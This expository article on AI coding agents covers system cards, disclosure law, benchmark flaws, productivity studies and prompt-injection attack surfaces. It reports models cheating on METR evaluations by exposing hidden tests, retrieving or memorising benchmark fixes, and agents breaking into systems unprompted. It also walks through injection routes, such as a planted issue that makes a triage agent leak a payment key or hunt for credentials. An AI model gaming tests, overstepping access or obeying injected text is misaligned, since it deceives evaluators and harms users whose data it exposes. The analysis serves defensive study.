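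A developer can be candid in some parts of a card and selective in others. An admission that makes the developer look bad, such as a transcript of a failure or a raised estimate of risk, is fairly reliable evidence, since the company had little reason to invent it. A favourable comparison deserves less trust when the same company wrote the tasks, chose the rivals and decided which results to publish. If a card doesn't mention a problem, that is even weaker evidence that the model doesn't have it, as the developer may never have tested for it.

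### What outside reviewers find and what the law requires

Most agents come with much less documentation than the models from Anthropic and OpenAI. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026, Staufer and colleagues examined 30 agents on the market, using public documents and correspondence with their developers. They found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the agents and no information about external tests for 23. Only four of the 13 most autonomous agents, including Codex and Claude Code, had developers who disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent's own behaviour. The index predates all five models in the table of launch claims, but a longer system card does not necessarily supply the missing safety information.

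The gap exists because a system card usually describes a model, while a customer buys a model inside a harness. In OpenAI's computer-use safety test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.0% in a generic harness and 4.3% when OpenAI added Auto-review, a Codex feature that checks proposed actions. A company that put Sol in its own harness without such a check could cite OpenAI's system card and still sell a product that behaved quite differently. Companies commonly offer other developers' models in their own harnesses. GitHub, for example, offered Gemini 4 Carbon in Copilot on the day of its general release.

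California has made part of this disclosure compulsory. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. The Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million. Anthropic responded to the law with its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it cites in the Fable 5.1 launch post.

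The EU's AI Act directs more of the information to officials. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they used for training, but they give their technical documentation to the EU's AI Office only on request. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents to the authorities. Anthropic says EU transparency rules for AI-generated content required it to add an invisible watermark to the text of models released after 2 August 2026, including Fable 5.1, and to provide a way to detect it. It first offered the detection method to groups such as regulators, journalists and independent researchers.

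Neither law requires a developer to publish how often hidden instructions hijack its coding agent, how many overnight runs fail, or how the agent behaves in each permission mode. California counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The damage from an agent wiping one company's customer database would normally fall far below that threshold.

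## Benchmarks and field studies of the advertised capability

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks, each with an automatic check. The percentage in a launch table is the share of those tasks that an agent passed. Field studies follow programmers who use agents in their own work, and measure how long the work takes or how much the programmers produce. Agents now do very well on several of the best-known benchmarks. Field studies also show gains, but these look much smaller when researchers count finished software instead of code.

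### From a bug report to a percentage

Many coding benchmarks follow the design of *SWE-bench* (2023), a set of 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects. Each problem starts from an issue that the project's own programmers have already resolved. The agent gets the text of the issue and a copy of the project from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. The tester then runs tests that the agent has not seen. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the agent solves the problem only if every test passes, both those that the fix should make pass and those that passed before. Developers use the same kind of check as a reward in training.

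The tests don't measure how well the code is written. If the web shop's discount bug were a benchmark problem, an agent that produced the right totals with fifty lines of tangled code would get full marks.

The meaning of a benchmark score depends on the tasks in the benchmark. According to Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, scored 87.6% on a benchmark of command-line work. It scored 64.8% on a harder version, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*. Snorkel AI also lists it first on Senior SWE-bench, with 39.3%, and on SWE-bench CLI, which requires changes across several files, with 16.6%. None of these scores measures the share of a programmer's job that the model can do, because the tasks are not a random sample of programmers' work.

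Chance also affects the scores, since a model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, draws on 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of the benchmark, using three models and two harnesses. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Most papers report only one run per task, so an advertised improvement of two or three points may be noise.

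### How SWE-bench wore out

In October 2023 the best model on the original SWE-bench was Anthropic's Claude 2, which solved 1.96% of the problems, or about 45 of them. Flaws in the benchmark partly explain the low score. Some tests rejected correct fixes, some issues were too vague to act on, and some tests failed because of how the tester had set up the computer. In 2024 OpenAI had expert engineers review 1,699 of the problems, three to each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard entry in the benchmark tables published with new models.

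By February 2026 the best score on the benchmark was 80.9%, only six percentage points higher than half a year earlier, and OpenAI investigated why progress had slowed. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

In 49 of those problems, the tests required details that the issue didn't mention. One issue, from the code checker Pylint, is a request for diagrams that show Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't name, so a working solution that uses a different name fails. In another 26 problems, the tests checked work that the issue didn't describe. For example, an issue from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but the original pull request fixed three, and the tests check all of them.

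OpenAI audited only problems that were hard for a strong model, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full 500, and there may be more among the unaudited problems.

OpenAI also looked for memorised answers, because the issues and their fixes are public and AI developers train models on public code. It had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns, adjusting its approach each time. All three models could reproduce parts of some problems or their fixes. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identifier, reproduced the issue text and the exact fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled a parameter that the tests required but the issue did not clearly ask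 for.

A score can be too low because of faulty tests or too high because the model memorised answers. An agent that solved every problem except the 82 faulty ones would score 83.6%. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 96.0%, so it must have passed at least 62 of the faulty problems. It may have inferred some of the unstated requirements from the surrounding code, but such a high score on this benchmark suggests it had seen some of the answers.

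OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. It later audited SWE-bench Pro as well, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Over eight months, the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Codex agents reviewed these, with a researcher making the final decision, and 200 were found to be broken. Engineers reviewed the same tasks, five to each task, and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

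Some faults in SWE-bench Pro make scores too high. The engineers identified weak tests, which let an incomplete fix pass, as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents put the figure at 4.1%. There is reason for caution because OpenAI competes on the benchmarks it audits. However, it names example problems that anyone can check, and its own models were among those that had memorised answers.

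An agent can also look up an answer during the test. Cursor, which sells a coding agent, examined runs on SWE-bench Pro and found that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the existing fix in 63% of its successful runs instead of working one out. When Cursor sealed the project history and restricted internet access, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of Opus's original score, but the score dropped by only 14, so Opus could apparently have solved roughly three quarters of those problems without looking up the answer.

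An agent can pass a benchmark legitimately and still produce a change that the project would not want. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), human maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed SWE-bench, because the code was poor or ignored the project's conventions. Newer benchmarks are designed to measure this directly. One of them, Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0 (listed in Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*), has 132 private tasks and grades whether a maintainer would accept the agent's change. Keeping the tasks private makes memorisation less likely, but it also prevents outsiders from auditing them as OpenAI audited SWE-bench.

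### One benchmark, several scores

Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks range from software and machine learning to science and security. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, each with its own computer environment, a human-written solution, and tests that check the outcome (*Terminal-Bench*, 2026). The agent can use any method to reach that outcome.

This benchmark needed repairs too. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks and released the corrections as version 2.1. The scores of the 19 agents they tested rose by up to 12 points, but the ranking hardly changed (the correlation between old and new was 0.958). The ranking of a wide field of agents is therefore more reliable than any one agent's score. Among the top agents, whose scores are close, even the ranking can depend on who ran the test.

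GPT-5.5 has four published scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which range over almost ten points. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) gives OpenAI's figure as 88.0% and Anthropic's figure for the same model as about 81%, in a simple harness called mini-SWE-agent. Terminal-Bench's public leaderboard lists the model at 83.4% in OpenAI's Codex and 78.2% in Terminus 2, the benchmark's own harness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 83.1% in Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2. GPT-5.5 was therefore slightly ahead when each model ran in its maker's product, but behind when both ran in Terminus 2.

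Terminal-Bench 4.0, from August 2026, has 66 tasks. Its maintainers removed eight tasks from the previous version, two of them because every current model always solved them, and fixed 19 others. They also gave agents eight hours per task, so that slow runs would rarely count as failures. The table compares results for the same models from OpenAI's launch table for Astra (as reproduced by Vellum), the public leaderboard, and Artificial Analysis's independent runs.

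| Model | OpenAI's launch table | Public leaderboard, each model in its maker's harness | Artificial Analysis, one harness for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.7% | 58.2% ± 2.8 | 59.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 57.9% ± 3.8 | 52.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.3% | 53.9% ± 3.2 | 49.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 37.3% ± 3.8 | 39.9% |
| Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 | 1.9 points | 0.3 points | 7.1 points |

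OpenAI's model leads Fable 5.1 by less in OpenAI's own table than in the independent runs, and the harness probably explains much of the difference. According to an archived post in The Code, Artificial Analysis had switched to mini-SWE-agent, which is not tailored to any developer's models. Both Claude models scored about five or six points lower with it than in Claude Code, while both OpenAI models scored slightly higher than in Codex. The leaderboard is more useful to someone who plans to buy Claude Code or Codex, and Artificial Analysis's results are more useful to someone who plans to build their own harness.

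Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5.1 "with fallback", which means that a weaker model answers requests blocked by Fable's safeguards. Some of the tasks involve security, so part of Fable's score may come from the weaker model, which complicates the comparison.

Each of the 66 tasks is worth about 1.5 points. The leaderboard's margins cover only the variation between repeated runs of the same tasks. If the 66 tasks were a random sample of all command-line work, a score of 58% would have a standard error of √(0.58 × 0.42 / 66), or about 6 points, from the choice of tasks alone. Two models tested on the same tasks share part of that error, so a comparison between them is more precise than either score, but a lead of one or two tasks is still weak evidence that one model is better. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon second with 65.2%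 and GPT-6.2 Astra third with 64.1%, a gap of about two tasks between first and third.

Scores also depend on the computing resources available during the test. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six resource allowances. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), a summary of that study, reports that scores differed by 6 percentage points between the smallest and largest allowances. Up to about three times the specified resources, the increase mostly prevented crashes unrelated to the model. Beyond that, agents solved problems that they could not solve before. Version 4.0 uses Anthropic's method to set its resource limits.

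Launch tables rarely list what it cost to achieve a score. On the public leaderboard, GPT-6.1 Sol matched Astra's 58.2%, but its full run cost about $600, compared with about $3,300 for Astra. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 12.4% using 21.6 billion tokens, which cost about $9,600.

### How long a task an agent can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures an agent's ability by its 50% time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that the agent would have a 50% chance of completing. An agent with a 12-hour horizon may need one hour for a task that takes an expert 12, or it may need 20. The horizon does not measure how long an agent can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, so it is not comparable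 with the overnight and eight-day runs in the developers' advertising.

To find the horizon, METR gives an agent more than a hundred software tasks with known human times and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

`P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))`

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. Suppose an agent has a horizon of 12 hours and β is 0.7. It then has a 67% chance of success on a 6-hour task and a 33% chance on a 24-hour one. Its chance reaches 80% only on tasks of about 3 hours or less. Even at that success rate, few people would delegate work to an agent without checking the result.

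The method needs enough long tasks on which the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 but could not settle which attempts counted as successes. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

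| How METR treated the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

The estimate changes so much because the long tasks determine where the curve crosses 50%. If METR counts the cheating attempts as successes, the model passes so many of the long tasks that the curve is still above 50% at the end of the suite, so the estimate is extrapolated to task lengths that METR never tested. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the longest tasks take a person about a day, while 270 hours is almost seven working weeks. If METR leaves the attempts out, several of the long tasks have no data, which is why the confidence interval in the middle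 row is so wide.

The largest estimate is about 24 times the smallest, or more than four and a half doublings. At the long-run pace METR measured, one doubling every seven months, models would take more than two and a half years to improve that much. Progress has been faster recently, but the choice of scoring rule would still affect the estimate more than any plausible difference between two competing models.

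METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, is sensible for a buyer. A customer who asks for a working payment page has no use for an agent that only finds out how to pass the tests. But the rule can understate a model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, as Opus 4.8 apparently could on much of SWE-bench Pro. METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It judged from the general trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, that OpenAI's model was not far beyond its competitors. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the report, although METR says that they did not change its conclusions.

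METR also notes that the wording of the task and the harness's instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so users could in principle reduce cheating by writing clearer instructions. For ordinary software work, it is more practical to have someone read the agent's changes to the tests, because an agent that cheats can also produce a "3 passed" message.

### Programmers at work

Benchmark tasks come with a written description and a way to tell when they are done. On the job, a programmer may spend the day finding out what one colleague meant by a request and persuading another to accept the change.

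Product records show what people use agents for. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026 to find out what kind of work they did, who did it and whether it succeeded. A sample that large can reveal patterns that no experiment would catch, but it can't show whether people saved time because the records include no comparison with the same work done by hand.

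In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial comparing how quickly developers worked with and without AI tools. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports that the models of early 2025 slowed the developers down by 19%. The developers had expected AI to make them faster, and afterwards they still believed it had.

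Random assignment makes this good evidence that the tools caused the delay, at least for those developers. But experts in a large, familiar project have the least to gain from an assistant, and sixteen of them are a small sample. The tools are also long out of date, so the result is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The gap between what the developers believed and what was measured is still a reason to distrust surveys and testimonials in which programmers estimate their own time savings.

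METR started a follow-up with newer tools, but by February 2026 it had to change the design. One of the two reasons it gives in that month's progress report is that developers kept some tasks out of the study because they expected AI to speed them up and did not want to risk having to do them by hand. Suppose AI would halve the time for five of a developer's ten equally long tasks and do nothing for the other five. The true saving is 25%, but if the developer held back the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial would measure no saving.

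The second reason was that many developers now had agents working on several tasks at once. For example, three tasks might each take 40 minutes by hand and 60 minutes with agents, but the agents can do all three at the same time. A study that times each task would find that AI makes tasks take 50% longer, even though the developer finishes all three in one hour instead of two. METR is looking at other methods, including automatic analysis of agents' transcripts.

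Counting output avoids the timing problem. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported a study of 802 developers, a much larger group than METR's, in which AI use was associated with 2.09 times as many pull requests. But a pull request is only a proposed change. One developer can split a change into five small requests where another would send one large one, and agents make it easy to send many. The count also leaves out the time colleagues spend reviewing the extra requests.

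A September 2026 study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise correspondingly, according to MIT Sloan's article on the study, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

Both numbers can be true if agents speed up only part of the work. A rise of 180% means 2.8 times as much code. Suppose that writing code takes 36% of the time needed to produce a release, and that the rest goes on deciding what to build, reviewing, testing with users and fixing what breaks. If agents make only the coding 2.8 times as fast, a release takes 0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8, or about 77% of the time it used to, so the team can release about 30% more often. Even if agents wrote the code instantly, it could release only 56% more often. The 36% is an assumption chosen to fit the two numbers,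 and the real share surely varies, but any step that agents do not speed up limits the total gain in this way.

Other explanations are also possible. Some of the new code may be worthless, or it may create extra work for reviewers, which would slow the other 64%. Some may go into private tools that nobody releases. Releases are also an imperfect measure, since one can contain a single corrected typo and another a year's work. A team might also use the time it saved to improve each release rather than to release more often. The flat downloads are evidence against this last explanation, although users may take a while to notice that a program has improved.

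The field studies are therefore consistent with the benchmarks, because an agent can solve most well-defined coding tasks and still speed up a company's releases only modestly. A developer's claim that an agent completes days of work applies to the coding step, so a manager who multiplies those days by the number of programmers will expect far too much.

### Code that works but isn't secure

Functional tests check that a program does what it should, but they seldom cover what it must not do when someone gives it unusual input, and security depends mostly on that.

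The web shop's finished line of code passes all three tests, but nothing in it stops a discount from exceeding 100. If the shop takes the discount from a form on its web page, a customer could enter 150, and `total([10, 20], 150)` would return −15, so the shop would owe the customer money. SWE-bench would still count the problem as solved, and reinforcement learning with the same tests would reward the line.

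BaxBench, a 2025 study by Vero, Mündler and colleagues, asked models to write the server side of web applications in 392 tasks, then ran functional tests and attacks on the results. The best model, OpenAI's o1, wrote working code for 62% of the tasks. On average, the researchers could break into around half of the programs that worked. Because the models wrote the applications from scratch, BaxBench does not show how an agent behaves in a large existing project, where it might follow the secure patterns in the surrounding code or accidentally break them.

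*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao et al., December 2025) tested that case by giving coding agents 200 feature requests from open-source projects. An agent that used Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 61% of the requests, but only 10.5% of its solutions were both working and secure. About five in six of the working solutions therefore had a security flaw. Adding hints to the requests about the likely vulnerability did not solve the problem.

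Zhao and colleagues chose only requests for which human programmers had originally written vulnerable code. Most features don't have such a pitfall, so the five-in-six rate doesn't apply to everyday code. The study also has no fair human score to compare with the agents'. The result does show that, where security is difficult, passing functional tests is very weak evidence that code is secure.

Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, and some of the new models are far better at finding vulnerabilities. They could use that skill on the code they write, but a high score on ExploitBench does not show that they do. Models in that benchmark are told to look for a flaw, while a user who asks for a discount field usually doesn't mention attackers.

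## Why autonomous tool use widens the attack surface

A system's *attack surface* is all the points where an attacker can influence it or extract something from it. A coding agent has a large attack surface because it reads text by many people its user doesn't know and acts with the user's permissions. An attacker can use that text to change what the agent does, without waiting for it to write insecure code.

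### One stream of text

Suppose a customer reports a bug in the web shop and the owner asks an agent to fix it. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) uses a bug-fixing agent like this one to express the problem as a formula:

`F(p ‖ d)`

Here *p* is the owner's instruction, *d* is the bug report, ‖ joins them into one string, and *F* is the model. If the customer adds a different request to *d*, the model receives both requests in one string.

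The harness labels the parts of the context as system instructions, user messages or tool output, and developers train models to give tool output the least authority. But the labels are also tokens, and nothing beyond the model's training enforces them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) therefore treats labels and warnings as useful engineering practice but not as a hard security boundary. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that the models it examined judged who had written a passage more by its style than by its label.

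Programmers found a fix for a similar problem in databases. Suppose a visitor to the shop's website types a name, and the site looks up the order by pasting that text into a command in SQL, the language of most databases. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead can make the database execute it. This attack is called SQL injection, and prompt injection is named after it. The fix is a *parameterised query*, in which the program sets the structure of the command first and the database treats everything the visitor types as a value, so the text can't become a command.

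In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that comparing the two is dangerous because it leads web programmers to expect an equivalent fix. A database engine processes commands and values differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) adds that SQL's grammar lets a program tell commands from values, while natural language has no grammar that does this. For example, "Delete the second paragraph" is an instruction if the user writes it, but it may be data if it appears in a bug report about a text editor.

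Even a perfect separation would not determine what an agent should do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, several universities and other organizations, points out that agents often need to follow instructions they find during a task, such as how to use an unfamiliar service. An agent that ignored a project's note about which package to install might never get the tests to run. Outside text can also do harm without giving instructions. A false report that the shop's discounts are amounts of money could lead the agent to put the old bug back.

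### The confused deputy

The idea that a program can misuse its authority on someone else's behalf long predates language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code for the machine, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the operating system let it write there. Tymshare's billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

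Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and its own special permission, and no way to indicate which one it was using. He proposed using a *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and so could not have directed the output to the billing records, for which the customer had no capability.

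A coding agent is in a similar position because it uses its owner's access to files and services while reading text from strangers. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because he doubts that anyone can remove the confusion from the model itself. The attack on Hardy's compiler used its normal function of writing debugging output to a named file. An agent composes its own actions from what it reads, so an attacker can get it to make requests that its developer never anticipated. Capabilities would still help, because a malicious issue can't get the agent into another repository if its key opens only one.

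Hardy also observed that the compiler's code was correct when Tymshare wrote it, and became wrong only when the company gave the compiler its extra permission. Similarly, a model that summarises bug reports harmlessly in a chat can become a security risk once someone connects it to a private repository, even though its weights are the same.

### What each capability gives an attacker

Early work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced *indirect* prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in web pages, emails or code that someone else's model retrieves. They demonstrated it on Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion tools and applications they built themselves. They compared processing such text to running a stranger's program. They also described a worm that spreads when an email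 assistant reads an infected message and sends it on to other people.

Greshake and colleagues also predicted that attackers might only have to state a goal and leave the method to the model. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of this in a coding agent. Given a hidden instruction to find cloud credentials, the agent first searched the entire disk, then switched without further guidance to a more efficient search of the user's home directory. Someone writing an ordinary malicious program would have had to anticipate the machine's layout. The skills that developers train into agents, such as recovering from errors and persisting with a task, therefore also help attackers.

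Liu and colleagues note that a successful injection in a chat produces bad text, which the user can still reject. If the target is an agent, the injection can cause it to take an action. The table compares a chat model that has no tools or saved memory with a fully equipped coding agent. Many chat products now search the web and remember past conversations, so they fall between the two.

| Capability | Chat model without tools | What it adds for an attacker in an agent |
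|---|---|---|
| Reading outside content | Sees only what the user types or pastes | Strangers can reach the model through issues, web pages and other people's code |
| Reading private files | Can reveal only what is in the conversation | Source code, customer records and settings become available to steal |
| Shell access | Can suggest a harmful command | Can run the command, install software or create a new user account |
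| Network access | Can show a link that the user has to open | Can send data out and fetch further instructions |
| Stored credentials | Has none | Can use the services that the user's keys open, such as cloud servers |
| Persistent memory | Loses the injected text when the conversation ends | One saved instruction can affect many later sessions |
| Plugins | Has none | Their authors can put text in the context, and may change a plugin after the user approves it |
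| Subagents | Has none | Bad instructions can spread between agents, and a subagent may have tools that the first agent lacks |
| Unattended runs | A person sees each reply before acting on it | The agent reads more outside text and takes more actions before anyone notices |

An attacker often needs very little access to use the route in the table's first row. The weakest attacker that Maloyan and Namiot consider can open an issue or publish a web page but can't enter any private system. Attacking through plugins takes only slightly more. According to Liu and colleagues, publishing a skill requires a Markdown file and a week-old GitHub account, and there is no security review.

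Network access is hard to rule out because so many tools provide it. A tool that loads an image from a web address can leak a secret contained in that address. Subagents can also provide network access. Willison reports a demonstration by the security company PromptArmor in which a malicious web page led Google's Antigravity to collect credentials and send them out through a subagent that controlled a browser.

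Stored credentials make a hijacked agent look legitimate. When the agent sends GitHub a request with its owner's valid key, GitHub can't tell whether the owner wanted it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions the agent is authorized to take.

Unattended operation is becoming the norm. Willison noted that in 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, classifiers check actions that the user would otherwise have had to approve. The user is interrupted much less often but no longer reviews each action, so security depends more on the classifiers.

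Combining capabilities also multiplies the possible attacks. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe an attack as an untrusted source paired with a dangerous *sink*, a tool that can change or disclose something. The slides list five kinds of source (emails, pull requests, web pages, dependencies and outdated files) and five kinds of sink (the shell, files, the network, GitHub and cloud services), which makes 25 possible routes. Each new source adds five more. Many routes lead to nothing valuable, but a user who connects one more tool may open several without considering them.

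### Triaging a public issue

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives a simpler test for whether a set of tools is dangerous. Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", argued that an attacker can steal data when the tools together provide access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. He was particularly worried about MCP because it encourages users to combine tools from different sources, and no vendor can check every combination.

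Suppose the web shop publishes its pricing code as an open-source project and keeps everything else, including the key to its payment account, in a private repository. The owner asks an agent to *triage* new issues in the public project by labelling each one and proposing a fix where possible. Some pricing bugs depend on the private code, so the agent's connection to GitHub covers both repositories. Willison describes a real exploit of this kind of setup, in which one MCP connection could read public issues, read private repositories and create pull requests.

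A stranger now files an issue about discounts, with hidden instructions to look up the payment settings and include them in the fix. The hijacked agent reads the private file and opens a public pull request that contains the key, and the stranger copies it from there. The stranger never had access to the private repository, and GitHub allowed every action because the owner's credential covered it.

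The theft fails if the owner removes any one of the three elements, but each removal has a cost.

The owner can keep private data away from the agent by giving it a key that opens only the public project and running it in a sandbox that holds no other secrets. The sandbox is needed because a restricted GitHub key doesn't protect a password stored elsewhere on the owner's laptop. The stranger may still hijack the agent, but there is no payment key to steal. However, the agent can't investigate bugs that depend on the private code.

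The shop could keep untrusted content away from the agent by letting it read only issues written by staff. This works well for many internal jobs, but not for triaging public issues. An employee could rewrite each public report for the agent, but that would take much of the time the agent was supposed to save, and the protection would fail if the employee pasted in text from the original report.

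*Without external communication.* The agent could read both repositories and save its proposed labels and fixes as a private draft, which the owner checks and publishes. This keeps most of the benefit, provided that the owner reads the draft and the draft can't load images or other content from the web. An agent with any public output can still leak something, even if it only applies public labels. A choice among eight labels conveys three bits, so a hijacked agent could in principle reveal a key of 40 hexadecimal characters, which holds 160 bits, through the labels on 54 issues. That would be slow and rather conspicuous.

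The trifecta describes theft. A hijacked agent can also do damage without sending anything out, for example by deleting the shop's order history. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which Willison's post partly inspired, covers this case by widening the categories:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

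Meta's rule is that an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session, at least until injections can be reliably detected and refused. An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent with B and C, which can change production systems but receives only data filtered by author.

An agent may also switch between combinations during a session. In the shop, it could first read the issue and search the web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before opening the private repository. The order matters because the stranger's text stays in the context after the switch.

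Meta's rule depends on classifying systems correctly. According to Meta, an injection has no meaningful impact on an agent that has A and C but no access to anything sensitive. The triage agent without private access would still have all three properties if it could merge its own changes. A stranger could then use it to put malicious code into the public pricing project, which other shops install. The project's repository contains no secrets, but it is a sensitive system because other people trust its code. An owner who thought of B only as private data would wrongly classify the agent as having only A and C.

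### Three sources of harm

Suppose an agent uploads the shop's customer list to a public file-sharing site. The harness could record exactly the same tool call whether a stranger hijacked the agent through an issue, an employee asked for the upload in order to steal the list, or the agent was trying to send a large file to a colleague and chose an unsuitable method.

In the first case, prompt injection, the attacker is an outsider. In the second, the attacker is the user, who gets the agent to help with or without deceiving it. Willison distinguishes injection from *jailbreaking*, in which a user tricks a model into breaking its developer's rules. He worries that programmers who confuse the two will ignore injection because they think a jailbreak embarrasses the vendor but doesn't affect them.

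The third case involves no attacker. The agent may make an error or exceed its authority to complete the task, for example by using a password it happened to find. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that no outside attacker directed the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. This case is sometimes hard to distinguish from the first, because an outdated instruction file can mislead an agent just as a malicious one can.

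Safeguards that work for one source of harm may do nothing for another. Training a model to refuse harmful requests helps when a user openly asks for malware, but it may not stop an injected instruction to open a pull request, which looks like normal work. Approval prompts can stop a hijacked or mistaken agent if the user reads them, but a dishonest user will approve the upload. An employer's network restrictions could prevent harm from hijacked agents, mistaken agents and dishonest users if the employee can't switch them off. Meta acknowledges that the Rule of Two does not cover agents' mistakes or the help they give attackers.

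*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes enforcing limits on actions regardless of their cause. This makes sense for prevention, since the customers lose their privacy in all three cases. The cause still matters afterwards, when the shop has to decide whether to block a stranger, dismiss an employee or change the agent.

### Whether prompt injection is solvable

OpenAI has written that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). David C also thinks it may never be completely fixed in the way that SQL injection can be. These are informed judgements, but Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) claim to have a proof in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*.

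A model turns each token into a list of numbers, and it uses the same list for a given token whether the owner or a stranger wrote it. Later layers of the model combine these numbers with information from the surrounding text. Pant and colleagues ask how well an ideal observer could tell from the numbers whether a passage came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted passages are equally common, the observer's error rate is:

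`error = ½ × (1 − TV)`

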